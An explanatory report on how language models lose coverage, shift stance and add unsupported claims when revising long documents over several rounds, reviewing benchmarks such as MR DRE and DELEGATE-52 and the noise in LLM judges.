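# Stance Drift and Loss of Coverage When Language Models Revise Long Documents over Several Rounds

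## How a language model revises a document and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in some text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use such models to draft reports, essays and briefings, and also to revise them: a user supplies a draft, asks for a change, reads the result and asks for another. Each pass of this kind is a revision round. The model receives a draft, with or without feedback, and returns a new draft, which goes into the next round. (Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, define the task formally for research reports.)

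A model can carry out every request in a series of revisions and still return a document that argues for something slightly different, omits topics an earlier draft covered, or makes claims nobody has evidence for. These failures are easy to miss because the natural check after a revision is whether the model did what the user asked.

Feedback can come from a person, another program or the model itself. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an output, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four iterations. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but almost no gain in mathematics. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school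 mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. They also repeated a Self-Refine task that requires the model to include 20 to 30 given concepts in a text. With a better first prompt, the score fell from 81.8 for the initial draft to 75.1 after self-correction.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, summarises the current position as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". Correction without an external signal still has some value, according to the survey, when the model can recheck an explicit constraint such as a word limit. In one study it describes, of literary translation by nine models, refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and pulled the text towards the refining model's own tendencies instead of correcting the draft's errors.

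### Regeneration and scoped edits

A language model can revise a document in two ways. In regeneration, it writes the whole document again with the old draft in its input. In a scoped edit, it changes only specified passages and leaves the rest as it was. The user may not be able to tell which happened, since both produce a complete document.

When a model regenerates a document, it predicts every token in turn rather than copying the sentences it should leave unchanged. The old draft strongly influences these predictions, so the most likely token is usually the one in the draft. When it isn't, the model may shorten a phrase, merge two sentences or drop a qualifier, and it then writes the text that follows to fit the new wording.

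Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, measured how much of this rewriting is avoidable, using 482 pairs of original and correctly edited text. Two thirds were repairs to computer code, and the rest were edits to short documents such as meeting notes. Depending on the collection, 74% to 98% of the edited version could be copied from the original in whole lines. A model that regenerates the document writes those lines again and is, in Liu's phrase, "free to drift" on them. The percentages show how much text could drift this way, but Liu did not count how often it does.

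Even a low error rate matters when a model regenerates a whole document. Suppose a model alters the meaning of one in every hundred sentences it should reproduce. If a user asks it to fix three sentences in a 200-sentence document, it will alter about two of the other 197 on average, and the chance that all 197 keep their meaning is about 14%.

Scoped edits avoid this by leaving the copying to an ordinary program. In the search-and-replace format, the model writes the passage to find (the anchor) and its replacement, and the program makes the substitution, so the model never outputs the text outside the anchors. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) compares what the model must generate under each method. A rewrite requires all the unchanged text plus the new text, while search-and-replace requires the anchors plus the new text.

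A targeted edit can land in the wrong place. If the text used to locate the edit occurs twice in a document, the location is ambiguous. Liu found that search-and-replace instructions built from known correct edits reproduced the intended text in only 81% to 94% of cases. With formats that use line numbers, exact reproduction fell from 100% to about 15% when Liu shifted the numbers by at most one line. Locating the change may be harder than writing it. In a small test of 64 edits to Wikipedia text, *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* reports an edit accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 for a model that received the correct locations and 0.38 for the same model working from predicted ones. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors correcting model-written answers to patients, one doctor asked the system to remove the third sentence and noticed that it had deleted the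 second. Highlighted changes helped the participants catch such errors, but such highlighting is harder to provide when every sentence is new.

Models also tend to change more than the task needs, whatever the format. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) documents this for code repair, where an unnecessarily large rewrite can pass every test and so go unnoticed if only correctness is checked. Further training reduced the tendency, which suggests that it is more a default habit than a limit of ability. For prose, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that models scatter their edits and often change the meaning substantially, while people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues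 (2026) had models revise scientific abstracts. The weakest abstracts improved to about average, and the strong ones got worse. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, and human editors in the same study also tended to harm passages that were already good.

### Stance drift, coverage loss and unsupported claims

The stance of a text is the position it takes on a claim, including how strongly it takes it. "The charge may reduce traffic" takes a weaker stance than "the charge will reduce traffic" because "may" is a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how certain a claim is. Stance drift is a change in stance between drafts when nobody asked for the change and no new evidence justifies it.

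Coverage is the share of required points that a draft contains. Researchers usually score it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. Coverage loss occurs when a revision drops or weakens points that an earlier draft covered. For example, a revision weakens a point when it reduces a paragraph on costs to a remark that costs need attention.

An unsupported claim is a statement in the draft that neither its cited sources nor the source text supports, though it may be true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a question about who currently holds an office, paired with a passage that names the previous holder. An answer that copies the old name is faithful to the passage but wrong. The new name may be correct, but the passage does not support it. So if a model adds an accurate figure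 from memory while revising, the figure counts as unsupported until somebody finds a source for it.

Each definition allows for legitimate change, and the amount of altered text is a poor guide to whether a change is legitimate. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses the share of a document that survives word for word as one of its measures, but cautions that a good revision may rewrite much of the original. A revision that keeps 99% of the words can still reverse a claim by deleting a "not".

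### An invented example

Suppose a brief for a city council recommends a congestion charge, provided that new bus services are running first and low-income residents pay a reduced rate. The brief covers ten points: traffic, revenue, air quality, bus capacity, low-income residents, shops, camera costs, the privacy of number-plate records, exemptions for disabled drivers and the council's legal powers.

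In round one, the user asks the model to open with the recommendation. The new draft begins, "The council should introduce a congestion charge once the new bus services are running." The recommendation no longer includes the reduced rate, so the brief now recommends a different policy. Coverage is intact because the section on low-income residents is still there.

In round two, the user asks for a timetable. The model adds a sensible one, but the new draft omits the paragraphs on shops and on number-plate privacy, which reduces coverage to eight points out of ten.

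In round three, the user asks for the air-quality paragraph to be more concrete. The model changes the claim that the charge "may improve air quality near main roads" to a claim that it "will cut nitrogen dioxide near main roads by 18%". That figure appears in none of the user's documents, and the model cites no source for it. The model has also replaced "may" with "will", which is a second case of stance drift. The request made an unsupported claim more likely because it asked for detail that the documents lacked, and a careful human editor would have asked for a source.

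The model did what the user asked in all three requests. The same changes to the text could have been justified under different circumstances. If the user had said in round one that the council had ruled out reduced rates, dropping the condition would have followed an instruction. Cutting the privacy paragraph would also have been correct if the user had requested it. A monitoring report containing the 18% figure, supplied in round three and cited, would have supported the new sentence. If the user had supplied a study showing that the charge would merely push traffic into residential streets, the brief could have turned against the charge without any drift. An evaluator therefore needs the request and the evidence available at the time, as well as the two drafts, to judge whether a revision failed.

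A user who asks for a brief half as long authorises cuts without choosing them, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to drop the material on shops or on camera costs. Cutting a condition on the main recommendation is worse, because it changes what the brief advises.

### How losses accumulate

If a model keeps a share *r* of the remaining points in each round, the share of the original points left after *n* rounds is *rⁿ*. With *r* = 0.9, a document keeps 90% of its original points after one round, 81% after two, 73% after three and about 66% after four. The invented brief kept eight of its ten points after three rounds, which is equivalent to keeping about 93% in each round.

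The formula assumes that every point has the same chance of being lost in every round, independently of other points and earlier rounds, which may not hold in real revisions. Suppose five of the ten points are central and never disappear, while each of the other five survives a round with probability 0.8. The expected loss in the first round is still 10%, but after four rounds about 70% of the points remain instead of 66%, because the vulnerable points tend to disappear early and the remaining points are less likely to be lost. Losses can also cluster, as when the model drops a whole section, and a lost point can return if earlier drafts are still in the model's input. Experiments that put a document through twenty edits measure the accumulated loss directly.

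### The LLM judge

One person can check ten points in four drafts in an afternoon, but checking thousands of drafts by hand would take too long. Most experiments therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. The judge may compare two drafts and pick the better one, or score a single draft against each criterion of a rubric.

A language model judge's verdicts can depend on the order and length of the texts it compares. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner from summaries of matched length, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Without length control, the longer summary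 won 74% of the decided comparisons. Letting the judges declare a tie and write an analysis first helped a good deal. Even then, the verdict on informativeness, meaning how much of the important content a summary keeps, changed with the order in a median of 43% of cases, against 4% for fluency. This is a problem for measuring coverage, since informativeness is the criterion closest to it. The experiment had no human ratings, so it does not show how often the judges were right.

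Scoring one draft at a time avoids any effect of draft order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria in the rubric also affects scores.

Judges also vary between runs. When Zarei and colleagues resent identical prompts, 2% to 15% of the decided verdicts changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 50 comparisons for each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The order of the answers varied between those runs, so the figure includes order effects as well as noise. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. In the setting closest to repeated revision, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight successive versions of each of 39 tables in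 three passes. The top-scoring version or versions were the same in all three passes for only 41% of the tables. A system that keeps the highest-scoring draft would therefore often have kept a different one on another run.

Noise in a judge's scores can look like coverage loss. If a judge reads the same draft twice and marks one covered point in twenty lower the second time, an experiment will record a 5% loss even if the revision changed nothing. Scoring an unchanged draft twice gives a baseline to subtract.

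Averaging many runs makes a score more stable but does not make it correct. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although their correlations with human marks were similar. Switching between versions of a model changed scores by up to 133 points. An experiment that changes judges between the first and last drafts could therefore record a large decline when the documents had not changed, or hide a real decline.

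## Research reports revised on user feedback

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Each report answers a fixed question, so a judge can score every draft against the same expert-written rubric and detect lost coverage. Chen and colleagues released a benchmark built this way, MR DRE (Multi-turn Revision of Deep Research Agent Evaluation), in January 2026.

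The questions and rubrics come from three existing expert-written collections: 101 questions from ResearchRubrics, 100 from Dr. Bench and 65 from ResearcherBench, which covers AI and machine learning. The average rubric has 13 to 26 criteria, depending on the collection. Five agents answered the questions and then revised their answers. Two are commercial products, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. LangChain's Open Deep Research is an open framework, which ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in this study. Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu are open systems whose developers trained the models to write research reports.

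Each first draft went through three separate revisions, one for each kind of feedback. Content feedback is a request for something the draft lacks. A program picks a criterion that the draft fails to meet in full, and a language model turns the judge's explanation of the failure into a casual request. One such request was to explain how a model called S1 shows that small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones. Format feedback is a request for a change of presentation, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms, and should leave the content unchanged. The third kind is always the same sentence: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

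Two of the researchers checked 100 of the simulated content and format requests and found at least 90% of them satisfactory on every measure, including whether they sounded like a real user's. The simulated users never give vague or contradictory feedback, though real users sometimes do.

### How MR DRE scores a revision

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each criterion a score of 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it does not cover it. Coverage is the weighted average of these scores, where *sᵢ* is the score on criterion *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight:

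coverage = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Some criteria in ResearchRubrics have negative weights because they describe things a report should avoid, such as misinformation. The denominator of the score includes only the positive weights, so a perfect report still scores 1.

To check citations, a language model splits the report into separate factual claims, and the judge compares each claim with the pages it cites.

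citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The judge checks claims only against the cited pages, so a claim without a citation counts as ungrounded even if it is true. Groundedness is therefore faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have a citation. An agent that removes citations lowers its groundedness even if the claims stay the same.

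Two more measures compare one draft with the next.

incorporation rate = requested criteria that score 1 after the revision ÷ requested criteria

break rate = criteria that scored above 0 before and score lower after ÷ criteria that scored above 0 before

Format feedback has no requested criteria, and the judge decides only whether the revision followed the request. The break rate is unweighted and counts a drop from 1 to 0.5 the same as a complete loss. It also counts a revision that introduces a fault described by a negative criterion. A break rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of the content was lost.

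Even so, a break rate of that size outweighs the benefit of a single request. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight and the first draft fully meets 12 of them, for a coverage of 60%. The user asks for one more, and the agent adds it but loses 30% of the original 12, or 3.6 criteria on average. The new draft meets 9.4 criteria, so coverage falls to 47%. If every broken criterion keeps half credit, coverage falls to 56%. Coverage would rise only if the agent broke fewer than one in twelve of the criteria it had already met, or fewer than one in six if every broken criterion kept half credit.

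### Results after one revision

Each agent incorporated more than 90% of each kind of specific feedback, except that Sonar followed only 85.5% of format requests. The break rates, in per cent and averaged over the three question sets, were much less reassuring.

| Agent | Content feedback | Format feedback | Reflect and revise | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 19.8 |
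| Sonar Deep Research | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 21.5 |
| DR Tulu | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Average | 31.5 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 21.8 |

Chen and colleagues report that the agents break 16–28% of previously covered content. This headline range matches the last column, which averages each agent's rate over the three kinds of feedback. Real users are unlikely to send the three kinds in equal numbers, and someone who mainly asks for additions can expect a rate nearer 31%.

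Under content feedback, coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and question set, and both exceptions involved DR Tulu. The average fall across all 15 was 5.8 points. This is smaller than the 13 points in the worked example, probably because many of the breaks were partial or because the revisions also began to meet other criteria that nobody had asked for.

Format feedback lowered coverage in all 15 combinations, by an average of 6.7 points. It had a lower break rate than content feedback, but a format request adds no new criterion to offset the losses, so asking for a glossary can reduce coverage as much as asking for a new section.

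In one example, a user asked for more variety in sentence length in a report on the history of the software company Palantir. The revised passage is livelier but leaves out the company's product for commercial clients and its plans to grow beyond government work. Chen and colleagues use the example to show a missing paragraph, but the stance changed too. The CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were customers in the first draft, while in the revision the company's software "became vital to" their analysts. A coverage score would not detect this change in stance, because both versions cover the topic.

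Asking the agents only to reflect caused the least damage but also the least improvement. Coverage changed by about one point on average, and only the OpenAI agent and Sonar showed a statistically significant fall. LangChain's agent gained about 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback with a specific target leads agents to edit more aggressively, and that this editing also affects unrelated content.

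Citations deteriorated under every kind of feedback. Tongyi's agent does not write citations, which leaves 36 comparisons across four agents, three question sets and three kinds of feedback. Faithfulness fell in 35 of them. Sonar had by far the worst results. After the request to reflect, 68% of its reports had no citations, and its faithfulness score fell by 56 to 67 points. A fall that large suggests that the study scored reports without citations as zero. The claims in those reports may have been as accurate as before, but readers could no longer check them.

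After self-reflection, LangChain's agent had a different problem: its average report contained about 11 more factual claims, but only about 2 more that were supported by a cited page. It was also the only agent whose coverage improved under self-reflection. Some of that improvement may consist of unsupported claims, because the coverage judge checks whether a report contains a point without checking the citation.

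### Results after several revisions

To test longer sequences of revisions, Chen and colleagues used 75 questions on which every agent's first draft had missed at least four criteria. Each agent wrote a first draft and revised it three times, with one new content request per round. The researchers compared each agent's coverage with an oracle score, the coverage it would have reached by meeting every request in full without losing anything it had already covered.

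A person could meet this modest standard by pasting the requested paragraphs into the first draft and changing nothing else. By the fourth draft, the OpenAI agent was 9 points short and Sonar was 26 points short. Sonar and Tongyi made little progress over the three rounds or went backwards. The other three improved gradually, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%.

The agents also undid some of the revisions they had made in response to earlier feedback. Sonar's second draft satisfied 90% of the requests made up to that point, but its fourth draft satisfied only 66%. By the fourth draft there had been three requests, and agents generally met the newest one about 90% of the time. If Sonar did the same, its fourth draft satisfied only about 54% of the two older requests. The agent had the earlier feedback in its input throughout.

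If losses were permanent, a break rate of 25% per round would leave 42% of the first draft's criteria covered after three rounds. Coverage did not fall nearly that far, so revisions must also restore lost points or add others. The simple formula for accumulated loss therefore overstates it here.

When Chen and colleagues included more missing criteria in each message, incorporation stayed high, coverage rose further and the break rate fell. They suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that specific requests lead agents to edit aggressively, since a message with several missing criteria is more specific than one that just asks the agent to reflect.

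Both could be true if a single request tends to shift the whole report towards its subject, while several requests on different subjects shift it less in any one direction. In another of the printed failures, the report's first section was about the language model DeepSeek V3, but after the user asked for more on a related model, R1, the revised report opened with R1 instead. The experiment did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, sending three requests in one message puts the draft through one rewrite instead of three.

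### Noise, length and the age of the agents

Some of the recorded breaks may be noise in the judge's scores, and Chen and colleagues report no baseline from scoring unchanged drafts twice. They set the judge's temperature to zero, which reduces random variation but may not remove it. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different LLM judge scored 82 answer-criterion pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 71, or 87%. Some disagreements of this kind would count as breaks.

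Two of the MR DRE researchers examined 30 of the recorded breaks. They agreed with 95% of the judge's scores for the first drafts and 97% for the revised ones. This is useful evidence that most recorded breaks are real, though the sample is small and the researchers knew the judge's verdict when they gave their own. The sample contained only breaks, so it cannot be used to estimate how many the judge missed.

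The results put a rough limit on how much the judge's noise adds to the break rates. The same judge scored the same first drafts against the same rubrics for all three kinds of feedback, so noise should add about the same amount to each rate. That amount can't exceed the lowest rate, 13% for self-reflection. That leaves at least 18 of the 31 points under content feedback as real losses, unless the judge is noisier on heavily rewritten reports. The gap is wider for LangChain's agent, 8.5% against 38.6%.

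Length is another complication, because MR DRE does not penalise it. Sonar's reports averaged 9,452 tokens against 4,516 for the other agents, which partly explains why Sonar had the highest coverage on first drafts. An agent that shortens a report during revision will also tend to lose coverage. This may have happened with the OpenAI agent, whose reports contained about 13% fewer factual claims after content feedback. LangChain's agent had the highest break rate in the study, breaking 38.6% of covered criteria under content feedback, but the number of claims in its reports rose slightly, so it must have replaced material instead of trimming it.

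Chen and colleagues say they do not know what causes the breaks. Edit plans and a separate reviser both lowered the break rate without eliminating it.

The agents all date from 2025, and much stronger models are now available. The study tested only one larger model, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, and used only ten questions because each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. The model broke 19% of covered criteria after content feedback and 5% after self-reflection. Both rates are lower than the o4-mini agent's, but coverage still fell by 11 points after content feedback. Ten questions are too few to tell how much the larger model helped.

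A rubric of this kind also doesn't show whether a report still recommends the same thing. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) makes a small comparison between the last draft an agent saved and its final report. In 39 of 41 cases where the text had changed, the final report kept to the side the agent had been assigned. Many of the rewrites were extensive, so heavy editing can leave the direction of a recommendation unchanged. However, the count covers only which side a report took, so it would miss a lost condition or a stronger verb like the one in the Palantir example.

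### Feedback on how the agent did its research

The content requests in MR DRE name a missing point. A human reviewer might instead say that the research was shallow or relied on the wrong kind of source, and leave the author to work out what to add. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested revision in response to this second kind of feedback in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*.

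They used 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark of research questions in ten fields, with 1,998 criteria in all. GPT-4.1 looked for a pattern in the criteria a draft had met and missed, then wrote two or three pieces of advice. It was instructed not to reveal figures or name the documents the agent should cite. For a report on deepfake detection, its advice was to find the primary legislative texts and work from their provisions. The next draft identified the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and the date for compliance, and the report's score rose from 50 to 79. However, that draft omitted a statistic about harm to women that the first draft had contained.

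GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the research and writing inside LangChain's framework, which plans, searches and writes the whole report again in every round. They revised each first draft once using MR DRE's bare request to reflect and, separately, twice in succession using process-level feedback.

In the results below, the score is a weighted percentage. The gains are the share of all unmet criteria that the new draft meets, whether or not the feedback addressed them, so they cannot be compared with MR DRE's incorporation rates of 90%.

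| Model | Revision | Change in score (points) | Unmet criteria gained (%) | Met criteria lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reflect and revise | +2.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | First process-level | +15.4 | 34.8 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Second process-level | +1.3 | 27.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reflect and revise | +0.1 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | First process-level | +11.4 | 36.9 | 16.9 |
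| GPT-4.1 | Second process-level | −5.0 | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reflect and revise | −0.5 | 26.2 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First process-level | +8.2 | 39.6 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Second process-level | +4.0 | 31.5 | 9.0 |

Self-reflection produced almost no net improvement, but it changed the drafts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's revisions met 199 criteria that the earlier drafts had missed, but no longer met 198 others. A noisy judge could produce the same pattern, as could an agent that wrote a new report of the same quality instead of revising the old one.

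The first round of process-level feedback helped all three models considerably. The feedback came from a model that had seen the rubric results, so the gains show what an unusually well-informed reviewer could achieve. Feedback also can't help with evidence the agent can't find. In a financial task, the feedback was to use quarterly company filings. The agent found some of the figures but reported another as unavailable. It also replaced a correct figure for net income with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt listed in the first draft, and the score fell from 14 to 10.

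The second round added little for GPT-4.1-mini and made GPT-4.1 worse. The rates at which revisions gain and lose criteria explain much of this. Suppose a draft meets a share *p* of its criteria, and a revision gains a share *a* of the unmet ones and loses a share *b* of the met ones. The gain is *a*(1 − *p*) and the loss is *bp*, so progress stops when *p* reaches *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). At GPT-4.1's rates in the second round, 27.2% and 23.6%, that point is 54%. Its draft already met about 60% of the criteria, so the revision lost more than it gained. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same calculation gives 78%, above the roughly 69% its draft met. The rates vary between rounds, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why an agent that loses a fifth of what it has covered in each revision soon stops improving, however good the feedback is.

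The same reasoning suggests that strong drafts are the most likely to get worse in another round. Sabharwal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second round had averaged 45 beforehand, while those that got worse had averaged 66. Regression to the mean would also produce some of that difference, since a draft that scored well partly by luck tends to score lower next time.

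The prompt told the agents to keep everything in the previous report that remained valid, yet only 1.8% of the five-word sequences in GPT-4.1's second draft reappeared in its third, along with 27% of the cited web addresses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 27% of the sequences and 54% of the addresses, and lost far fewer criteria. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that models that preserve more of the old draft regress less. This is plausible, but it rests on three models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote reports about four times as long and used about four times as much input text.

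GPT-4.1 replaced nearly all of its wording but still met 76% of the criteria it had met before. It seems to have covered most of those points by researching and writing them afresh. Neither study checked this by having an agent that had never seen the old draft write a new report on the same question. If that report met nearly as many of the same criteria, then GPT-4.1 was hardly revising its draft.

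An agent can keep much more of its text by updating the existing report than by writing a new one. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), consecutive reports from a system that updates its reports had an overlap score of 0.57 to 0.68, where 1 means identical text. Reports that another system generated independently each time scored 0.13 to 0.17. These scores do not measure coverage, however.

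Like MR DRE, Sabharwal and colleagues found that agents lose covered material when they revise, and that asking them to reflect brings little improvement. The two studies differ on how much damage specific feedback does. Both tested LangChain's framework with GPT-4.1-mini as its main model. After self-reflection, the framework lost similar shares of covered criteria, 8.5% in MR DRE and 12.9% on DRACO. With specific feedback, it lost 38.6% in MR DRE but only 14.5% in Sabharwal and colleagues' first round of process-level feedback.

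Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Process-level advice covers several weaknesses at once, and MR DRE found fewer breaks when a message had more targets. The DRACO prompt asked the agent to keep valid material. DRACO's judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, so a paragraph that loses detail but still meets the criterion does not count as a loss. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

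The two studies also reported opposite changes in citation scores. Scores on DRACO's citation criteria rose by 5 to 10 points after the first process-level round, while faithfulness in MR DRE almost always fell. DRACO's criteria assess whether a report uses appropriate sources, whereas MR DRE compares each claim with the page it cites. A revision can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second if it cites better sources that do not support its claims.

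## Working documents after twenty edits

Chen and colleagues could score research reports because experts had already written a rubric for each question. Most working documents have no rubric, and listing what a ledger, a recipe or a page of musical notation should still contain after each of thousands of edits would cost too much. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that avoids this problem by giving models edits in pairs, where the second edit should undo the first. If a model carries out both correctly, it restores the original document, so any difference in content is damage.

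The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, from accounting, Python code and crystallography to recipes, fiction and textile patterns. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, comparable in length to a typical MR DRE report, and five to ten pairs of edits. It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files on related subjects that are irrelevant to the edits. The researchers had each of 19 models make 20 edits in a row to a document.

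### How a round trip produces a score

For example, a model receives an invented ledger of 100 expenses, with an instruction to split it into one file per expense category and record the original order of the entries in a separate file. The model returns, say, six category files and the order file. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in the recorded order. A program then compares the merged ledger with the original.

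Any correct split into the six category files will merge back into the same ledger, so nobody has to decide what the files should look like. The order file is needed because splitting can destroy the sequence of the entries, which even a perfect model could not then restore. The models handle the split and the merge as two unrelated tasks. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, explains in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that they "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step".

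For each domain, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that turns a file into structured data, such as a list of entries with dates and amounts. A second program scores how similar two such structures are, from 0 to 1. Layout differences such as extra spaces don't affect the score, but a wrong amount lowers it. The researchers checked each scoring program by deleting parts of a document. A document missing a tenth of its blocks must score no higher than 0.9.

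Ten round trips follow one another, each with a pair of edits from the environment's list. If *s₀* is the original document and *sₙ* is the version after *n* round trips, then

*tₙ* = the model's output from *sₙ₋₁* and the forward instruction

*sₙ* = the model's output from *tₙ* and the backward instruction

reconstruction score = 100 × similarity(*s₀*, *sₙ*)

Each round trip starts from the last reconstruction, but the result is always scored against the original. An error from the first round trip therefore continues to affect the score unless a later edit repairs it. The researchers call each edit an interaction, so 20 interactions are ten round trips.

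Under this method, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions and returning the document unchanged. To see how often this happened, the researchers had an LLM judge check 12,409 single edits for whether the model had attempted the task, successfully or not. Models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of cases and only part of it in 16.7% of cases. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The method also can't identify which of the two edits caused a low score.

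Because the 52 parsers took a lot of work to write, the researchers tested whether an LLM judge could have replaced them. They gave GPT-5.4 pairs of original and reconstructed documents and asked it to rate how equivalent they were. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation was 0.47. The judges tended to overrate reconstructions that looked like the original but contained serious errors. Checking a rubric is easier, since the judge looks for one named point at a time, but this overrating is still a reason to suspect that the report experiments missed some damage.

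### Scores after ten round trips

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best reconstruction score after 20 interactions. The table shows its result and those of six other models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip (%) | Runs with a critical failure by the tenth (%) | Share of all losses due to critical failures (%) |
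|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 6.5 | 38.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1 | 13.7 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 13.9 | 55.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 15.8 | 60.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 21.9 | 68.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 25.3 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 lost about 50% on average. The 50% average depends heavily on which models the researchers included. They included GPT-4o, for example, which was already well over a year old when they published, and a reader choosing a model in April 2026 would have had little reason to use it.

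These figures are from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Scores rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, in March 2026. Laban told VentureBeat that models will soon reach the top of the scale if this continues. The April scores probably overstate the damage that newer models would do to documents of this size.

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after its first round trip and 71.5 after ten. It lost 20.6 points in the first five round trips and 7.9 in the last five. If it had kept 94.3% of the remaining score in every later round trip, its score after ten would have been about 56 (0.943¹⁰).

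The likely explanation is that the edits began to repeat, since an environment with five pairs of edits runs out of new ones after five round trips and starts again. The model can't have learned from practice, because each session started afresh. In a separate experiment, the researchers took about one environment per domain and had models perform the same pair of edits ten times. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it cycled through different pairs in the same environments. After one round trip, the scores had been 94.0 and 94.7. A given edit seems to do most of its damage the first time. The researchers expect that ten different pairs in every environment would have produced larger losses than they reported.

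Differences between documents would also slow the decline, just as losses slow when some points in a draft are more vulnerable than others.

The decline slowed but did not stop. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 interactions by reusing the same edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. The documents had still not settled into a form that the model could reproduce reliably, even though it had received every instruction many times.

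### A few large failures

The drop in score from 100 to 71.5 over ten round trips came mostly from sudden failures within individual runs rather than gradual decline. The document typically came back nearly perfect several times, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. These critical failures account for about 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and a larger share of every other model's.

GPT-5.4 had no critical failure in 45% of its runs. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 26.4 points across all runs, which is about 48 points per run that had any. The same calculation gives about 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's advantage comes mainly from failing less often.

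Few documents scored close to the average of 71.5. Some had minor damage and others lost around half their score, although later edits occasionally recovered a few points. Someone who tests a model on two or three edits is likely to see only the good rounds, since GPT-5.4 had a critical failure during the first round trip in only about one run in seven.

If that rate had held throughout, 78% of runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth round trip. The actual figure was lower, at 55%, probably for the same two reasons as before: repeated edits and differences in document difficulty.

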